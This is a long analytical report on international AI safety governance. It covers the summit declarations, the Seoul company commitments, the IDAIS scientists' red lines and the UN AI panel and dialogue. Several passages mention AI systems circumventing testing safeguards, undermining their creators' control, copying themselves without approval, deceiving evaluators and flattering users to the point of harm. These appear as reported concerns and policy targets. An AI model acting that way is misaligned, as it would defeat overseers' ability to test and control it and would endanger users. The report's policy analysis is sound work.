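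The United States gave no detailed reason for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their control over American technology companies. The statement would not have regulated anyone, but it supported the UN's plans for AI governance and called for attention to gender equality, inequality between countries and market concentration. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, was hostile to much of that agenda, which probably made signing unattractive regardless of what the text said about safety.

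If these were the real objections, France and India could not easily have met both, because more detail on governance might have satisfied the UK but would have given the US another reason to refuse.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India, which chaired the fourth summit, also had its text ready early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) went to EU delegations nine days before the leaders' meeting, and the version it contains differs from the final one only in small corrections and the list of supporters.

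That list grew after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Colombia is the latest addition.

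The supporters include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

India won this support with a text that requires almost nothing of its endorsers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The participants "take note of" six initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. If "take note of" is as neutral here as in UN resolutions, a government could endorse the declaration without supporting any of the six.

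India also left out most of what the United States probably disliked in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, gender equality, market concentration or the UN, and it does not use the word "governance". It refers to national sovereignty, industry-led measures and policies that "enable innovation", all of which suited the US administration. China needed less persuading, since it had already supported the Bletchley and Paris texts. The emphasis on sovereignty and on wider access for developing countries also matches what Chinese diplomats say about AI elsewhere.

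Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaint in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains even less on global governance and national security. Perhaps British officials saw no need for clarity in a document that committed them to so little. Or the American position may have mattered more to them in 2025 than they admitted. The prime minister's spokesperson claimed at the time not to know why the United States was refusing to sign.

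### How the warning faded and came back

The table compares the four summits on the three subjects that began at Bletchley and Seoul.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU | leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries at first, later 61, with the EU and African Union | 88 on 21 February, 91 on 24 February, later 92 |
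| United States, China, UK | all three | United States and UK | China only | all three |
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", with weapons and loss of oversight as examples | absent | absent |
| Scientific report | not in the declaration | named by leaders and ministers | absent | absent |
| Company safety commitments | not yet agreed | leaders "note" them | "we note the voluntary commitments" | absent |

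The New Delhi drafters may have softened Bletchley's warning about risks. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The shared wording is too ordinary to prove that Indian officials worked from the earlier sentence, but if they did, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "urgent" with "important".

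Severe risk returned to joint statements in September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission, acting outside the summit series, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body that would check compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This revived the idea of thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had raised two years earlier. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

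Recent events seem to have done more than the Bletchley text to revive the subject. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an official copy of the leaders' September statement, points to AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

France then hosted a smaller meeting on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The Élysée published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to "loss of control". Britain signed this time, but the United States and China did not.

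The November text lists earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for it. The list includes the Hiroshima Process, the September call and the company commitments from Seoul, but none of the four summit declarations. The text thus credits a document signed by companies but not the Bletchley declaration, in which some of the same governments had agreed on the danger three years earlier.

### The scientific report

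After Bletchley, the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the report that it had announced as chair. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers noted its publication and looked forward to the final edition. Leaders went a little further in the Statement of Intent, where they said they intended to use assessments such as this report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

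The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Neither summit's declaration mentions the report. In Paris, the participants instead reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel at the UN.

The report has nonetheless become an institution, with a chair, a secretariat and a regular publication schedule. It could continue without being mentioned in the declarations because it did not need a new mandate from each summit. Other expert documents also build on it, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus on safety research.

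It is less clear that governments share the report's account of the facts. They nominate experts to advise on it, but its authors decide what goes in, and governments do not approve the findings line by line. The authors can therefore describe risks that some governments would rather leave out, but a negotiator who cites the report cannot claim the other side has already accepted its conclusions. The leaders at Seoul came closest to such acceptance when they promised to be guided by the report, but China did not join that promise.

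### The company commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government supported none of the Seoul texts. The British and South Korean governments arranged the commitments. Every company accepted the same wording and then had to carry it out on its own.

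Each company that signed promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies were to publish their frameworks for doing this before the Paris summit.

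Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. When its testers find that a new model can do this, the company adds safeguards, such as having the model refuse certain requests, and tests whether people can get around them. If they still can, the company has promised to hold the model back. But the company chose the threshold and the tests, and it judges the results. Another company could set its threshold much higher and keep the same promise. Common thresholds set by governments would have reduced this problem. The ministers in Seoul planned to propose such thresholds, but the Paris statement doesn't include any.

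Shortly after the Paris summit, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework. Several had done so in the final days before the summit, so the deadline seems to have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies of this kind before the Seoul summit, in September and December 2023 respectively.

Part of this practice has since become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for something similar as a way to comply with the AI Act. Both resemble the earlier Seoul commitments, but this does not prove that lawmakers drew on them. The California legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary best practice.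 The law therefore builds on existing company practice, which Seoul had helped to spread.

In New Delhi, companies made two commitments, one concerning data on how people use AI and the other concerning the evaluation of models in more languages and cultural settings, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. These aims are useful, particularly in India, where many people want to use AI in languages for which developers have few tests, but they do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

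The November 2026 declaration returned to safety and went beyond Seoul on some points. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration omits the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. Five of the nine companies that signed it had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, are not among the signatories.

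### Did wider support require an emptier text?

Critics of the summits argue that hosts gained signatures by removing anything that governments might find burdensome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, partly because it paid too little attention to the risks of AI. The New Delhi declaration gives critics more evidence, since it has the most supporters of any summit declaration and mentions only voluntary measures.

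Removing content did not always win support, though. The Paris statement had already lost the severe-risk wording, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. In 2023, the United States and China had both accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm. That text required little of them, so rivals may be able to agree on a serious description of the danger as long as no duties follow from it. If so, India could perhaps have kept a warning in the New Delhi text and still won wide support. As hosts, France and India also wanted to talk about investment, access and development, and would probably have shortened the passages on safety even if no government had asked them to.

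Defenders of the series reply that the summits are valuable mainly because they keep rival governments talking. American and Chinese officials have few regular meetings on AI, and a summit that insisted on strong wording might lose one side or both. The Seoul texts support this argument, since they include the most detailed government statement on severe risk, and China did not join it. A weak declaration can keep the meetings going until governments are ready to agree on more.

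So far, no government that joined the declaration at New Delhi has had to do anything specific as a result, and neither the United States nor China signed the two stronger texts of late 2026. US-China relations did not visibly improve, judging by the title of Brookings' July briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The summits are also no longer the only forum of their kind. The UN's first dialogue on AI governance brought people from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

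The defence would be stronger if the summits led to a specific agreement between rivals, even a narrow one, such as a commitment by the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The November declaration contains a plan for sharing such warnings, but only among governments and companies that are already on fairly good terms.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so safety is back on the stated agenda. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction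 for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes new partnerships and initiatives among the government's aims.

According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), Switzerland also wants to emphasize developing countries' participation and connect technical standards and science more closely with practical uses. La Télé also reports that the planned budget is about six million Swiss francs and that the government has ruled out any influence for sponsors.

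Separately from the Geneva summit, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reported. The AI summit series will continue in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

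## Statements by scientists, from Asilomar to the AI safety dialogues

Scientists sometimes write consensus documents without a mandate from any government. The most successful case is probably the statement from a 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, in California, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into rules for laboratories the following year. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have asked governments for much more in five joint statements on AI safety. Similar ideas have since appeared in official texts, but it is hard to show that governments got them from the scientists.

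### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy the result. In the early 1970s they did not know whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment and called for a meeting on the dangers, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One kind gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

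The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed that most research on recombinant DNA should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wear laboratory coats and do not eat at the bench. At the second, they also stop pipetting by mouth and keep outsiders away. The third adds gloves, negative air pressure and weakened bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory. At the fourth, researchers work behind air locks and shower on the way out.

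A team that wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed the third level, because DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The second level was enough for frog DNA. Some experiments had to wait, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

Attendance was by invitation. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg and colleagues count 155 participants, of whom 51 came from institutions outside the United States and 21 were journalists. The organisers wrote a draft statement at the end of the third day. On the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted on amended proposals by a show of hands. Support was nearly unanimous, which is not consensus in the strict sense, and the participants did not vote on the final wording. The organisers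 redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved it in May.

### From statement to guidelines

The NIH funds much of the biomedical research in the United States. In 1976, after a public hearing, it issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles and made them binding on the research it funded. Laboratories that ignored them risked losing their grants. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, which also influenced private companies. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists learned more about the risks.

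The NIH's power over laboratories mattered most, but other things helped. The NIH had partly funded the conference and already had an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, so somebody was ready to use the text. The scientists had matched types of experiment to types of laboratory, much as a rulebook would. They also had a reason to want rules, since some of their experiments had been on hold since the 1974 letter and agreeing on precautions was the way to restart them.

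Some regulation would probably have come without the conference. A British working party had reported to Parliament on the subject in January 1975, and Berg and colleagues noted that national bodies in many countries were already drafting codes of practice. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* follows a European advisory committee that worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980. Asilomar contributed a detailed scheme that many of the affected scientists had accepted before officials made anything compulsory.

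The participants settled almost nothing about enforcement. The draft had a section on compliance, but they did not discuss it, and the organisers removed it, partly because it suited mainly American institutions. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Critics raised this with the NIH, and also objected that the scientists had an interest in the outcome and that the public had too little say.

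Many people outside the laboratories were more worried about the alteration of human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a *New York Times* report from 1975 that connected the research with this and with creating "armies of obedient slaves". The Asilomar scientists dealt only with the accidental hazards of laboratory work, which left the public's main worry unanswered. The NIH committee did not take up gene transfer into humans until 1983, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The Asilomar statement does not mention weapons either. States had negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention separately, and it took effect a month after the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). The statement's narrow scope probably made agreement possible in four days, and the laboratory work did turn out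 to be generally safe.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. They are Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the meetings with local partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists between 19 and 32 signatories for each of the first four statements. Most were academics, while others worked for the organisers or for AI companies, including Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic.

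The dialogues are unofficial, but a few signatories have worked for public bodies. Karine Perset of the OECD signed the first statement, and an official of Singapore's digital regulator signed the third.

Participants discuss the technical and political questions, draft a statement and adopt it by signing as individuals. The organisers mention no votes. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

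The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group, published the statement the day before the Bletchley summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and outside audits of frontier developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines, but did not say where the lines should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

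### The Beijing red lines

In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
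- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

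The fifth line protects the others, because a safety test is of little use if the model can fake the result. In the first line, the signatories required human assistance as well as approval, so an AI system that built its own successor with only a manager's approval would arguably cross it. Other lines use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", which a regulator would have to define.

The signatories wanted governments to enforce the lines by registering large training runs and making market access depend on meeting global standards. An international audit would check whether those standards were met. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a line. The organisers report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement, but they do not name the officials or describe any commitment.

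### The Venice proposals

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

The first is for emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on minimum measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response).

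The second proposal is a safety assurance framework, under which developers must show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. For example, if testers found that a new model sometimes copies itself to another server without help, this could put it above an early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which it might be close to a red line. The developer would then have to submit a safety case, an analysis meant to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing.

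The third is independent research on safety and verification, funded by governments and philanthropists. Verification means checking the claims that a developer or another state makes about its AI, for example through audits, software records or special features on AI chips. Without it, a government that kept to a red line would have to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

The Venice text builds on agreed language, as negotiators often do, although here the group was reusing its own. It also shows wording getting weaker. At Ditchley and in Beijing, the signatories had asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The version of the Venice text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), published soon after the meeting, kept a third as the target for the new research funds, but the IDAIS version has "a significant fraction" instead.

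### Shanghai and London

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of this repeated earlier statements but that the tone had changed. The signatories had previously described the risks as mostly in the future, but now wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

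Participants drafted and signed a fifth statement over three days in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Most of it concerns people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it mentions loss of control only briefly, near the end. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They did not use the term "red lines". In the full text, published in Chinese and English (Tsinghua University, 2026), they asked for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

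This may be easier for the US and Chinese governments to accept, because both can see criminals and terrorists as a common enemy. It is also closer to a rule a regulator could write than a ban on seeking power "unduly" is.

### Research priorities and a public appeal

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that sets no rules for AI developers. It has three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The second edition adds a fourth part, on how society can withstand failures and misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several governments' AI safety institutes, all contributing in a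 personal capacity. The four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee.

Rivals can agree on research more easily than on limits. If an American laboratory finds a way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, a Chinese laboratory can use the method too, and neither has to stop building models. Casper and Mindermann write that sharing such work has "little to no competitive cost". They also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better research will not help much if developers have no incentive to use it. The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. The companion report's ten principles are closer to rules.

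The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal published in September 2025. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reported more than 200 signatories, among them former heads of state, Nobel laureates, an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security. They wanted governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, such as bans on AI that impersonates people or copies itself. The call has far more signatories than the Beijing statement but is less specific, because its supporters did not settle on a list. Governments had not concluded an agreement by early December 2026.

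### Traces in official texts

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, states that unofficial initiatives such as the dialogues' Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed" later official negotiations. But it does not name a negotiation or clause they influenced, and it cites a paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum.

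A better clue to borrowing is a phrase in the statement that ministers issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They described the danger of a model replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". Two months earlier, the Beijing signatories had written "without explicit human approval and assistance". The phrase is unusual enough to suggest borrowing, and the Beijing red lines did reach the summit. Concordia AI published remarks from Seoul that recommend them to the international community as a model, although the ministers' text was probably close to final by the time of the summit. Both groups may also have drawn on the same technical work, because the ministers' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from researchers who had been testing models for this ability since 2023. A drafting record could show whether the ministers took the phrase from the Beijing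 statement.

In other cases, only the ideas are similar. In September 2026, 21 countries called for mandatory testing before release, a demand close to the one the London signatories had made in April. But the countries' leaders cited recent failures of AI safeguards, and those failures alone could have prompted the demand.

Chinese officials also talk about human control of AI, and some did so before the dialogues existed. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and other official statements, including texts on AI that deceives people or improves itself. MIRI is an American research institute that has long warned about loss of control. President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech in July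 2026, apparently for the first time, but a commentator in DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Party theorists seem to use the term more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power.

The scientists' influence in China is easier to see through people and institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argues that senior Chinese experts helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy at home by taking part in international forums and statements. Its examples are the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but IDAIS presumably had the same effect. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director attended the Shanghai dialogue that month, published a risk framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines on self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical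 risks, much like the Beijing list. It is probably the closest thing to uptake in China, although it comes from a laboratory and does not bind other developers.

### Advice for organisers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) offers guidance for anyone running such meetings. It describes two main benefits: participants may learn more about the risks and take that knowledge back to their own institutions, and the meetings may be a step towards formal cooperation.

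They also describe three ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might come away more excited about powerful AI than worried about it, share technical knowledge that speeds up development, or lose influence at home because others think they have been too friendly with a rival country. The last of these happened to some scientists in the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together experts from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. US President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the group for fear of political attacks.

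To reduce these risks, Guest and colleagues recommend funding without political ties, a neutral location such as Singapore, and participants from third countries. They advise organisers to run the meeting as a joint investigation rather than a negotiation. What people say can be made public, but not who said it. Small working groups can help when the main group gets stuck, and so can a bilingual glossary of technical terms. Guest and colleagues favour publishing a summary but are unsure whether to name the participants. IDAIS names its participants, which gives its statements more authority but makes attendance riskier for anyone whose government might disapprove.

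The advice comes from three earlier cases (Asilomar, Pugwash and a series of workshops on AI ethics), handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, and the authors' judgement. The study does not test whether dialogues work. Heide was also the press contact for the Ditchley meeting and now runs the Safe AI Forum, so the study is partly an organiser's account of good practice.

Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from private conversations between participants and their own institutions. If they are right, comparing texts will miss that part, and outsiders will find it very difficult to tell an influential dialogue from one that achieved nothing.

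### Did the organisers choose people who already agreed?

Critics can fairly object that these statements depend on who was invited. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who want to solve the problem and will follow the meeting's norms. They want participants to hold a range of opinions about the other countries taking part, but a scientist who thinks extinction risk is a distraction would probably not be invited. The same founders have led all five meetings, and their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

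*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong in democratic debate. Asilomar's critics made a similar complaint. But the Asilomar scientists were proposing limits on their own experiments, while most IDAIS signatories are asking governments to restrict other people's work. Asilomar's opponents could also at least speak at an NIH hearing before the guidelines took effect.

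The argument for these dialogues is that unofficial participants can discuss things that officials cannot. If an American diplomat suggested that foreign auditors might inspect US laboratories, Beijing could treat the suggestion as an offer, and it could cause a scandal in Congress. A professor can raise the idea, find out which parts the other side considers impossible, and drop it without consequences. Such talks can work out proposals in advance, such as the Venice proposals on verification and market access.

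The defence is partly convincing. Selecting the participants does not make the Venice ideas less useful to a negotiator looking for options, but it makes the signatures weak evidence that anyone else would accept those options. Organisers could learn more about what others would accept by inviting a few prominent sceptics and people with real authority over what the largest developers build, though the resulting statement would probably be shorter.

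## The UN's Global Digital Compact and the AI dialogue it set up

All UN member states can take part in the UN's own work on AI. In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and the panel presented its first report at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. The Compact has led to these institutions but not yet to any new agreement about AI itself, which governments will first attempt in 2027.

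### The promise of 2024

The UN's *Global Digital Compact* is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider set of UN commitments. Most of the Compact concerns internet access, online safety and data, but the last of its five objectives is about AI. In the Compact, governments committed to set up an independent scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also committed to set up a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", to be held alongside existing UN meetings.

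Governments left almost everything else open, including who would choose the panel and whether the Dialogue would produce a text. They asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to settle these questions with member states. They also agreed to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session (paragraph 74 in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*). That session opens in September 2027.

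### From promise to mandate

The talks on the panel and the Dialogue began in January 2025 and took seven months. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegates held five readings of the zero draft and three of its first revision, which was followed by three more revisions. Companies, researchers and civil society groups had three weeks in February to send written submissions. After the zero draft came out in March, the timetable included only one session for them, meant to inform them. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August without a vote.

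Delegates reused the Compact's wording where they could. On 4 June, the draft list of topics for the Dialogue had only two words on development, "capacity gaps". Three weeks later, delegates had added a long passage, copied almost word for word from the Compact, about bridging AI divides and helping developing countries with high-performance computing. The passage remains in the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

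The panel's mandate became much more precise. It has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an institution. They review existing research and do not test AI models themselves. Each year they issue one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the members can use it to inform governments' choices but not to tell them what to choose.

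Choosing the panel's members was evidently a sensitive matter. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that, in the May 2025 draft, a committee of 20 would choose them. Governments would nominate and elect half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. Delegates later dropped the committee. The Secretary-General now recommends a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. In early June the draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution requires them to do so.

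Governments were less strict with themselves. Paragraph 8, which contains their plans for a joint text on AI governance, changed in every version published that summer. The first three rows of the table come from drafts that the UN posted as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

| Version | What governments would produce | Who would lead the work |
|---|---|---|
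| United Nations, 4 June | a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact | not specified |
| United Nations, 24 June | a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review | two co-facilitators, appointed for the purpose |
| United Nations, 17 July | a declaration, negotiated by governments and open to endorsement by others | the co-facilitators of the review |
| UN General Assembly, 26 August | "common understandings on priority areas", agreed through consultations | the co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

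In June and July, governments were considering a consensus document with a name and a procedure. Within six weeks of the July draft, they had removed the words "negotiations" and "declaration" and the option for companies and civil society to endorse the result. It is unclear which governments wanted these changes. The final wording does not rule out a declaration, but the co-chairs will have to persuade governments to agree to one.

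Otherwise, the only text the resolution calls for from the Dialogue is a summary by the two co-chairs after each annual session. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and both must work largely within the UN's existing resources, topped up by donations. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, noted that the UN's digital office, which has a central role in supporting both, had only a handful of secure posts. They warned that technology companies could use donations to gain political influence.

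### Consultations and the Geneva meeting

The dialogue's first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Consultations began in January 2026, according to IT-Online. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that the co-chairs wrote to outside organisations in March asking for proposals. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived.

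Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members have no company that builds frontier models. A ministry in such a country can do something about a shortage of computers and trained staff, but very little about the safety of a model built in California. The ranking does not mean that governments dismiss safety, and people who volunteer a submission may not be typical of their group. Still, only governments will be parties to the result of the 2027 consultations, so their priorities will probably count most.

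The co-chairs organised the discussion around four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights and oversight. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* matched these themes to topics listed in the resolution, so the mandate shaped the agenda.

Attendance figures vary. A later United Nations page counts delegations from 163 countries, as does CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, which also reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts it at around 4,000 from more than 170 countries. Some of these counts may include people who registered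 but did not come, or nationalities as well as official delegations. All 193 member states were entitled to take part, and Brookings wrote that all of them sat at the table, but on the UN's figures about 30 apparently sent no delegation.

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. *The Internet Had a North Star*, a Tech Policy Press article by a contributor from the human rights group WITNESS, complains that some major frontier developers were absent and that the UN treated outside participants as guests with no share in decisions. At a Global Network Initiative event the day after the Dialogue, civil society representatives said that UN forums on AI had failed to make clear how outsiders' contributions affected the results.

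### A scientific report without recommendations

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's 40 members finished their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported from the opening day.

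According to Brookings, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It argued that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

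Even so, Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policies, saying that this would politicise the panel's work. The mandate left them little choice, since it requires the panel to be non-prescriptive. There is a good case for the restriction, because if the panel called for mandatory testing, governments that oppose testing would have a reason to attack its evidence too. But negotiators also need options, and nobody else in the UN process has the job of turning the panel's findings into proposals.

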